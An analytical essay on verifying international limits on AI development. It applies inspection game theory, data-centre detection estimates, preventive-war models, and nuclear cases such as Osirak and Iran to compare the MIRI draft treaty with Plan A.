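With a breakout time of a year, other states would have 11 months to act if inspectors noticed within a month that Iran was enriching beyond the limit. The deal also tried to speed up detection at undeclared sites by allowing at most 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious location. But the one-year figure applied to centrifuges that inspectors knew about, and a secret plant could have produced the uranium without anyone knowing that breakout had begun.

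The same limitation would apply to AI. B could calculate how long A's declared chips would take to train a forbidden model, and the two sides could negotiate a limit on chips that kept this time long enough. But the calculation would miss any chips B did not know about and any better training method A kept secret.

### Games between inspector and cheater

Game theorists have studied how inspectors should choose their moments. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who worked on nuclear safeguards, wrote the standard book on the subject, *Compliance Quantified* (1996). In its simplest form, the theory asks only whether the cheater is caught. Parshall takes from the book the condition that cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught is at least

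gain/(gain + penalty).

In Gan's game, the gain from cheating is 0.7 and the penalty is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. If the gain were nine times the penalty, inspectors would have to catch cheaters at least 90% of the time.

Avenhaus and Canty also analysed games in which the payoff is the time to detection. In a simple version, an inspector visits A once during the year and again on the last day. Each visit exposes any cheating that has already started, and A wants to cheat for as long as possible before being caught. If A knows that the first visit will come at mid-year, it can cheat undetected for six months by starting either on the first day or just after that visit.

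The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random. Let s be the moment A starts and t the moment of the visit, both as fractions of a year. A gets t − s if it starts before the visit and 1 − s if it starts afterwards. By waiting a moment longer, A loses that moment of cheating, but it may find that the visit has just passed, which would give it the rest of the year. The two effects cancel if the probability density of the visit, f, satisfies

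(1 − s)f(s) = 1, so that f(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The probabilities add up to 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, so the inspector always comes within about the first seven and a half months, and is more likely to come late in that period. A can then expect to cheat undetected for 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, whenever in that period it starts. Making the inspection date unpredictable cuts the lag by about a quarter without any extra visits.

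Poor inspections remove this advantage. If the surprise visit misses cheating half the time, the shortest expected lag the inspector can achieve is 1/√e of a year, or 7.3 months. This assumes that the visit on the last day never misses cheating.

A surprise visit also loses its advantage if A can tell when it is over. A can either cheat from the first day until the visit, or wait until the inspector has left and cheat for the rest of the year. The two periods add up to a year, so at least one of them must average six months or more. Inspectors therefore need the right to come back at any time, even if they rarely use it.

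### Finding undeclared data centres

In these games, the inspector knows where to go. For AI, finding the site may be the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI limit into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have more buildings to check.

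| Size of site | If the owner does not try to hide it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but searchers cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 H100e | Mostly detectable | Searchers cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e or fewer | Much harder to detect | Harder still |

The threshold of 10,000 H100e corresponds to about 10 megawatts of power. It rests mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better methods than the public does, so the true threshold could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't cover what happens after detection or how two rival states would check each other's enforcement.

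Other estimates are more cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips, and that searching for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may lack clear visual signs.

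More efficient chips would let larger projects stay below a threshold measured in megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the same power would run the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s after two years and 105,000 after five.

None of these studies estimates how many months a search would take. For a very large new site, the delay before detection could be short, since satellites can photograph its construction over months or years. B might find the building before A had trained anything in it, which would be far quicker than detection in any of the four treaty cases. A covert project in existing buildings would give no such warning.

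### How many inspections would it take?

Parshall's study of the electricity grid is the only one of these that gives odds of detection within a set time. It estimates how many buildings inspectors would have to visit at random, from a list narrowed down using electricity data, to find at least one site of a hidden training run within two years.

If H of N candidate sites hold hidden chips and inspectors make n visits, the chance that they miss every hidden site is about exp(−nH/N). With 130 hidden sites among 235,000 candidates, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. A larger training run is easier to find because it needs more or bigger sites.

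The next table gives the number of visits a year in the arrangement that is worst for the inspectors. The last row gives the average wait until the first discovery, calculated from these odds and assuming that all the sites operate from the start and inspectors visit at a steady rate.

| Size of hidden training run | 90% chance within two years | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
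| 10²⁶ operations | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Average wait for first discovery | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. In Gan's model, a wait of up to 31 months would deter cheating at the start of the pause, so an average wait of eight months would be enough.

The method has some support from experience. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers at thousands of sites in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the power customers' meters recorded.

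But the odds assume that every visit finds whatever is there. If visits succeeded only half the time, inspectors would need twice as many. The two-year target also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At today's rate of progress, the target would be four and a half months, and meeting it would take more than five times as many visits, or about 36,000 a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

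More importantly, Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data and enter any building. Those assumptions fit a government searching for a private project in its own country. If A's government ran the covert project, it would also control the data that B relied on. The study also covers only the American grid and excludes off-grid power.

Rival states have never accepted anything like this number of inspections from each other. According to Baker, the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia allowed between 10 and 28 a year. With 28 random visits a year, finding the 10²⁶ run would take about 160 years on average, and finding the 10²⁷ run would take 19. B would therefore need to know where to look before using a visit. The IAEA has the same problem with secret nuclear sites and depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

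Tracking chips from the factory would shorten the search. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new chips before they reached a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that public records already link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location, but B would know from a large gap in the records that something was missing.

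### Progress with few physical signs

Covert AI research would probably be harder to find than past weapons programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few of them. Nuclear programmes need reactors or enrichment plants, and inspectors can detect them by sampling for traces of uranium. Missile developers have to run flight tests, which eventually exposed the 9M729.

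A better training method may leave no sign outside the laboratory that developed it, and neither may many improvements to existing models. Developers can add abilities to a finished model with further training, which takes much less computing than building it did. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* caps such training at 10²³ operations. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips could reach that cap in three days. Inspectors who searched only for large data centres would miss both kinds of progress.

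The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest parallel among the treaty cases. Its laboratories looked much like those that made vaccines, just as a team doing forbidden AI research would look like any other group of programmers. Although the programme employed tens of thousands of people, its existence was confirmed only after 14 years, by a defector. If an AI project stayed hidden for that long, or even for the five years of the North Korean case, B would probably find it far too late. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a state with a permanent lead could be deterred only if the response came within 15 months.

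B would have to rely largely on people to reveal this kind of work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods could start quickly because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says some staff might report a secret project out of fear of what it was building.

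Automation could make human sources much less useful. Suppose each person in a covert project has a 1 in 300 chance each year of revealing it, by defecting, talking carelessly or attracting a spy's attention. A project with 300 people would stay secret for about a year on average. If AI systems took over most of the work and only 30 people remained, the average would be ten years.

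## Does discovering a secret lead make preventive war more likely?

Once state B finds state A's covert project, B can resume its own AI development, bargain with A or try to destroy the project. A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. B may consider one even if A has threatened nobody, because A's lead could soon be too large for B to counter.

### A promise that A can't make

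War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so two rational states would both do better with a settlement that gave each what it could expect from the war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that they may still fight when one is growing stronger, because nobody could later hold that state to a promise not to exploit its strength. Its rival may therefore attack while its chances are still good, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. According to Fearon, a declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

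Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this kind of war. Suppose A and B share something worth 1 a year. A war gives all of it to the winner permanently but destroys a fraction d of its value. A's chance of winning is p today and will soon rise by Δ. If both states are very patient, B prefers to attack now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is the cost of war. Let p be 0.5 and d be 0.2. B can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year from attacking now. If A's chance of winning will later rise to 80%, A could then get 0.64 a year by fighting and will accept no less. That would leave B with at most 0.36, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 70%, B can keep up to 0.44, so it waits. With these values, B attacks when A's chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points.

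The speed of the shift matters too, because A can keep the peace through concessions while it is still weak. Suppose A gives B everything until the shift comes in T years, and a unit of value next year is worth 0.9 units today. If P is A's chance of winning after the shift, waiting is worth an average of 1 − 0.8P × 0.9ᵀ a year to B, compared with 0.40 for attacking.

| A's later chance of winning | B attacks if the shift is less than |
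|---|---|
| 75% | Never attacks |
| 80% | 7 months away |
| 90% | 21 months away |
| 100% | 33 months away |

These concessions are very generous. If the two states kept sharing equally, B would attack up to ten years before a shift that made A certain to win. A lead that builds in a few months leaves almost no time for the many rounds of compensation that are possible when a lead builds over decades.

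The condition may also explain why nuclear powers have been so careful. If a war would destroy half of what the rivals share, d is 0.5, and no shift is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. The model also assumes that B knows how much stronger A will become, which is another reason to be cautious about it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

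### Attacking on suspicion

Covert projects also create the risk that B mistakenly attacks a state that isn't cheating. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study rivals whose power shifts because one of them decides to build weapons. If the other can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up and there is peace. If the build-up might stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. They use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

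A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A loses 1 by cheating and gains 3 if the cheating succeeds, in which case B loses 10. An attack always stops the project, but B then loses 2 and A loses 5, whether or not A was cheating. When A cheats, B sometimes gets proof and attacks. Without proof, B has to guess whether A is cheating.

| Chance that B gets proof of cheating | How often A cheats | How often B attacks | Share of attacks on an innocent A |
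|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 67% | 80% |
| 10% | 22% | 56% | 77% |
| 20% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 30% | Never | Never | – |

Above 25%, A no longer gains from cheating, so B has nothing to fear and doesn't attack. Below that, B attacks without proof often enough to keep A from cheating all the time. When B loses less by attacking, it makes more mistakes. If it lost only 1, it would be willing to attack on a 10% suspicion, and nine out of ten attacks without proof would hit an innocent A.

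In this game, better intelligence always reduces the risk of war. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) reaches a less comforting result. In its model, one state tries to build a nuclear weapon in steps, while another, with imperfect information about its progress, can attack at any time. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, a dissertation chapter with Muhammet Bas, sets out a similar model in detail.

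Suppose the watcher would win a war 85% of the time now, but only 50% of the time once the builder had the bomb. Whoever wins, each side loses the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake by fighting. The builder must complete two steps, with a 20% chance of completing each one in a given year. With the same discounting as before, the watcher should wait as long as the builder's chance of success in the coming year is below about 9%, assuming the builder makes the largest possible concessions in the meantime.

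If the watcher knows that the builder is still on the first step, it waits, because the chance of a bomb within a year is only 4%. If it discovers that the builder has reached the last step, it attacks, because the chance is 20%. If it discovers nothing for three years, it should put the chance that the builder has reached the last step at 37.5%, and the chance of a bomb in the coming year at 10%. A watcher that expects no better information would then attack, despite a 62.5% chance that the builder is still on the first step.

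In the chapter's simulations, better intelligence sharply reduces these mistaken wars but usually makes war more likely overall, because the watcher catches more programmes on the last step. When intelligence is poor to begin with, a slight improvement can make war less likely, because the watcher waits longer in the hope of news and the builder sometimes finishes first.

The two models disagree because they start from different situations. In the small game, A considers the chance of exposure when deciding whether to cheat. In the simulations, there is no agreement, and the builder keeps going regardless because the watcher offers it nothing for stopping.

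When the chapter allows for an agreement, better monitoring helps. Once the builder has reached the last step, a deal requires a credible threat of war and

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]C ≥ λS.

Here λ is the builder's yearly chance of success, τ is the chance that the watcher detects renewed work, C is the two sides' combined losses from war, and S is the shift in the odds of winning. With the numbers above, τ has to be at least 62.5%. If C were a fifth smaller, τ would have to be at least 84%. Smaller losses can make the threat of war more believable, but they also shrink what the two sides gain by avoiding war, and the watcher has only that gain to offer for compliance and take away for cheating.

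Bas and Coe also tested predictions about nuclear deals against the historical record and found that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or nearly finished, and least likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and keep building. A might similarly keep a covert AI project partly to trade it for concessions later.

### Early, midway or late

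B's response to discovering the project depends on how much of the shift is still to come. In this example, d is again 0.2 and B is very patient. The third column gives A's eventual chance of winning a war if B only resumes its own AI development.

| When B discovers the project | A's chance of winning now | A's later chance | B's yearly value from attacking | B's yearly value from resuming development |
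|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Midway | 55% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Late | 80% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

If B discovers A's secret lead early, it can counter it by restarting its own AI development. This works only if A believes that B would restart, which depends on how much B fears an open race. If B discovers the lead midway, restarting would come too late, but B can still counter the lead by force. If B discovers it late, B faces the same future as in the midway case, but it has already lost its best chance to fight and does better by accepting A's terms.

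Faster detection can therefore make war more likely if it moves discovery from late in the project to midway through. In the earlier timeline for A and B, the response window was 18 months and B needed five months to respond, so resuming development was enough if B found the project within 13 months. Suppose an attack makes sense from month 13 to month 24, and B discovers the project at a random time.

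| Average detection lag | Found early | Found midway | Still hidden after month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 19% | 13% | 67% |
| 18 months | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| 6 months | 89% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 months | 99% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

Cutting the average detection lag from five years to 18 months raises the chance of a discovery that leads to war from 13% to 22%. The chance falls below 13% only when detection becomes much faster than that. The table covers only cases in which A cheats, and faster detection should make cheating rarer. Improving monitoring from poor to mediocre is therefore most dangerous when the rival is determined to cheat however likely it is to be caught.

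A also has to consider what B will do when it discovers A's lead. If A has a model that could cripple B's networks, A may want to use it before B attacks. Powell calculates that no peaceful division is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d, where 2f is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first. If d is 0.2, no division is stable once that difference exceeds 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since even the leaders of 1914, who had extreme views about striking first, didn't reason this way. Such advantages seem more likely to make an existing crisis harder to settle.

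### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that French and Italian engineers were building near Baghdad. The reactor was publicly known and under international safeguards, but Israel attacked because of what it suspected Iraq would do with it later.

The bombs destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a declassified American intelligence assessment, called this a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Later research suggests the attack made matters worse. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in money and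 scientists at the site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. A decade after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

These accounts can be reconciled, because Saddam may have wanted nuclear weapons all along without having a serious programme to build them. Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors* (1981) summarises a discussion that October in which he explained why he had expected the attack and why he wanted such weapons. The summary doesn't show whether the bombing created that wish or only made it more urgent.

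It is also hard to know what would have happened if Israel had done nothing. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), also by Braut-Hegghammer, reports that Osirak was meant to give Iraq know-how, not plutonium for a weapon. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes American documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already quietly contained the danger. If so, Israel destroyed a site that other states could watch, and Iraq replaced it with secret work. Defenders of the attack can reply that Iraq might later have acquired a more suitable reactor and used what it had learned at Osirak.

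Other attacks have had mixed results. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them against targets that were officially peaceful and under safeguards. An article in *International Security* suggests that the effect depends on how far a programme has got. A state with little technology may give up because rebuilding is too expensive, but one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince it that it needs a bomb. This is only a hypothesis, supported by very few cases. If the same is true of AI, force would work best early on, when B usually would not need it.

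### Iran since 2002

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had few working centrifuges, so other states could respond without force, and for years they relied mainly on inspections, sanctions and talks. In 2009 American, British and French leaders exposed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. At about the same time, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran replaced within months.

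The 2015 nuclear deal held back Iran's programme until the United States left the deal in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the measure inspectors use, though Iran would first have had to enrich the uranium further.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan. In March, the US director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The attacks were therefore a response to how quickly Iran could build one, as in Bas and Coe's model, rather than to proof that it had decided to.

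The strikes severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years. But the strikes couldn't remove what the surviving engineers knew. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check the stockpile of enriched uranium since the attack. For those months, at least, the strikes left other states knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material than before.

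Iran had been under suspicion for more than two decades before the strikes. Its rivals could wait because enrichment was slow and measurable, and each round of talks or sabotage gave them some more time. B might have none of these advantages against a covert AI project.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The sabotage would range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

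Debs and Monteiro's result gives the idea some support, because the threat of preventive attack keeps the peace when each side can see what the other is building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry mainly about visibility. They think rivals can probably see and sabotage today's leading projects, which need many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival government to get in. They rate the risk of war under this system as high.

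Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND disputed the analogy between nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage a rival's AI development in 2025, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A government can tell when nuclear weapons have hit its cities, and it threatens to retaliate afterwards. To carry out a threat of sabotage, it would have to attack first, based on an estimate of how far a rival's research had got. There is also no obvious point at which a training run becomes intolerable, so each side might draw the line in a different place.

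Covert projects are especially hard to target. An open race takes place in enormous data centres, whereas a state cheating on an AI limit would use the smallest and best-hidden sites it could. A rival can't sabotage sites it hasn't found, and if it attacks on suspicion, it will sometimes hit ordinary data centres.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of attack is a reason not to race at all. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, rivals would see a project to build it as a threat to their existence. The project would risk a great-power war unless rivals didn't understand its importance, didn't know about it or expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale, which is more convincing for a national crash programme than for a covert project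 with a few hundred thousand chips. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons may not rule out such a war, because an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman point out. Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how much this expectation matters. Suppose a strike on A's data centres destroys 2% of what the rivals share and has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that destroys another 90%. The expected share destroyed, d, is then 0.11, and B would strike to prevent a shift of about 12 points or more. If the chance of nuclear war is 40%, d is 0.38 and the shift has to exceed 61 points. A government that felt sure, perhaps wrongly, that it could control escalation would therefore be much more willing to attack.

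### What an attack could destroy

An attack on a covert AI project could destroy chips, buildings and power supplies. It couldn't reliably get rid of hidden copies of the model or of what the engineers had learned. At most, B could hope to slow A down long enough to catch up.

The length of the delay depends on how many of A's chips B can find. Suppose A needs two years to replace what it loses, and the pace of research is proportional to the square root of computing power. If B destroys 90% of the chips, A's research runs at 32% of its former pace for those two years, and A loses about 16 months of progress. That is longer than the four to eight months that now separate leading AI models from their closest rivals, so B could probably catch up. If B finds only half the chips, A loses seven months.

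These figures assume that B's data centres survive. A would have strong reason to strike back at them, and if both sides lost the same share of their chips, A would still be ahead. A would also keep its best model, and a few thousand surviving chips might be enough to attack B's networks with it.

After a strike by B, A would probably spread its remaining chips over smaller sites and stop admitting inspectors, much as Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981. B could strike again whenever it found something, but it would have less information for each search. If A had nuclear weapons, B could hardly force it to accept the kind of inspections that ended Iraq's programme after the Gulf War.

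## Which treaty terms reduce the gain from cheating?

An attack can't reliably undo a covert AI project, so states A and B have good reason to make such projects less rewarding before anyone starts one. A treaty can shorten the detection lag, shorten the response delay, slow the growth of the cheater's lead, or reduce how much of the lead survives discovery.

In the earlier example with a permanent lead and a 10% discount rate, A has reason to comply only if B's response takes effect within about 13 months of the first breach. Faster detection and faster responses help B meet that deadline. The other two kinds of term, which slow the lead's growth or destroy part of the lead, extend the deadline. They are interchangeable in this model, since halving the speed at which the lead grows has the same effect as letting it grow and then destroying half of it.

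| Share of the lead that A keeps | Longest tolerable time from breach to response |
|---|---|
| All | 1.1 years |
| Half | 2.0 years |
| A quarter | 3.2 years |
| None (the cartel) | 6.9 years |

Two detailed proposals use these terms very differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Plan A, released in July 2026, would let AI advance slowly under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together.

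### Detecting cheating sooner

A chip register lets inspectors look for missing chips as well as hidden buildings. Under MIRI's draft, every group of chips with more than 16 H100e must be in a declared facility, and the owner's government must list each chip's location, type and serial number. Governments update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so A can't take working chips off the list by reporting them broken and then use them elsewhere.

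The draft's timetable starts with the largest groups, which could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations soonest:

| Size of group | Time to reach the limit | When authorities would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that chips use less precise arithmetic and so run about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's own legal deadline, which gives governments only 120 days to register everything.

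Plan A has similar rules. Astral Codex Ten explains that chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at several billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors. Many of the systems that Plan A needs don't exist yet, and the plan allows about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, finding that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could probably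 verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This finding answers Friedman's objection better for declared sites than for hidden ones.

MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, with access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year, so B would have to save them for places where it already had evidence. More seriously, the United States and China, the only initial members of the governing council, would both have to approve each inspection, so A could veto a visit to its own covert project. MIRI took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it.

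A veto would at least make B more suspicious, and the draft lets B act on credible evidence without the council's approval. But an innocent state might also refuse an inspection to protect a military secret.

Whistleblowers could tell B where to look. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops people from reporting a breach and require the parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check what AI developers are doing.

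In the earlier example, a covert project with 30 people stayed secret for ten years on average. If legal protection tripled each person's chance of exposing it, the average would fall to three years and four months. Legal protection might have much less effect on a state project, because the government that promised to protect whistleblowers would be the one they were exposing. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country. Rewards might persuade more people to talk, but MIRI warns that governments may see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

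### Responding sooner

Governments can be slow to act even when they have good evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States announced in 2014 that Russia's banned missile violated a treaty, but did not decide to leave the treaty until four years later.

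Responses agreed in advance would leave less to argue about. Under MIRI's draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If the state cooperates, an inspection could take place about a week after the complaint. But A could veto any finding against itself, so penalties that depend on the council would be least useful against the two states that matter most.

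Automatic penalties would avoid the veto, but they would sometimes punish an innocent state. If B waived them whenever it had doubts, A would have a reason to create doubts. Small early penalties, such as extra inspections, would make mistakes less harmful but would do little to stop a project close to success.

The draft also removes the response that most of the earlier models rely on. If B catches A cheating, it can't simply resume its own AI development. It must first give 12 months' notice that it is leaving the treaty, and hand over or disable its large groups of chips during that time. MIRI thinks that superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, so it doesn't regard a new race as a remedy. Its draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure or military strikes against the covert project. The parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate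 attack of this kind.

Force may take effect sooner than a restarted AI programme, but B first has to find the chips. B also has to believe that A would keep its promise not to retaliate, even though A has just broken another promise.

If an agreement allows B to restart, B can shorten its delay by keeping chips, engineers and training plans ready. But A can keep the same things ready and use them to cheat, so this spare capacity helps B only if it shortens the delay by more than it shortens the response window. In the earlier timeline, B found the project in month 9 and responded with 4 months to spare. Suppose spare capacity cuts B's delay from 5 months to 2 but speeds up A's project so much that the window closes after 12 months instead of 18. B would then respond in month 11, with only 1 month to spare.

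The parties could keep their reserves switched off under seal. MIRI's draft requires this for chips whose use inspectors can't verify. B could then restart quickly and would know if A broke a seal. That warning would help little if A could gain a decisive lead within days.

MIRI also considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others much more time to stop it. MIRI rejected this option because it thinks monitoring can work and because the world would lose the use of existing AI.

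### Slowing the covert project

MIRI's draft treaty restricts computing power and ideas. Its training limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The council can also cap yearly chip production to keep any state from stockpiling enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

Without restrictions on research, these limits would become ineffective. It now takes 16 H100 chips two years to reach the limit. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days four years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

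The draft therefore bans research on better general-purpose training methods, training across unmonitored sites and more efficient AI chips. It allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Declared training runs above 10²² operations may use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

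MIRI accepts that banning research is normally a bad idea. It also concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue an entirely different approach to AI undetected. Under a ban, a covert project would get few new ideas from outside, but its rivals would be making no progress.

Plan A does almost the opposite. It lets computing power grow, tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and requires developers to publish how they train their models. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Companies would have less reason to search for discoveries they couldn't legally keep secret, and regulators would steer them towards using more computing power instead.

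A covert project could read everything the others published, but it would struggle to use methods that work only at very large scale or depend on huge collections of training tasks. The main objection to publishing is that nobody could withdraw a method that made small stocks of chips dangerous, and the chance to publish first might still be enough to keep researchers looking for new methods.

For a rough comparison based on the earlier estimates, suppose A's hidden chips let it advance at 7% of the old pace in either case. Under Plan A, published research adds another 5 percentage points, and the legal frontier advances at 17% of the old pace.

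| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project after five years | 4 months ahead of the legal frontier | 3 months behind |
| Legal frontier | Stopped | Advances until the mid-2030s, then pauses |
| Computing power available for a race if the deal fails | Similar to the start, if the council caps chip production | About 300 times as much by 2034 |

Each month here means a month of progress at the old pace. If the legal frontier stopped advancing after five years and publications ceased, A's project would need more than three further years to catch up under Plan A.

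Plan A therefore does more to keep a covert project from getting ahead while the agreement lasts, but it makes the end of the agreement more dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* notes that a version limiting computing power instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

### Making new computing power reversible

Plan A protects against a faster race mainly by making the growth in computing power reversible. If the deal failed, the two countries would lose the data centres built since it began and return to roughly the computing power they started with.

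In Gan's model, two years of growth in computing power cut a covert project's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7. Removing the added computing power from both the project and its rivals would return the catch-up time to 12 months, as long as AI research methods hadn't improved.

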